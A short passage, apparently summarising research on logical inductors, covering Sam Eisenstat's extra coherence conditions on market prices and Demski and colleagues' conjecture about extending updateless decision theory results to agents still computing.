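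Sam Eisenstat proposed extra conditions on the probabilities of such long statements, so that each day's change in prices counts as an ordinary update on the new prices. The conditions still permit a market that assigns probability one to its prices never changing, so that any actual change would have probability zero. Soto and Demski had earlier defined a version of UDT for logical inductors, but Demski and colleagues say it wasn't very good and led to no theorem about self-modification. They now suggest further conditions, such as requiring the expected value of a sum to equal the sum of the expected values. They conjecture that some combination of these conditions would let them extend their results on UDT 1.0 to agents that are still computing, but they haven't proved it.
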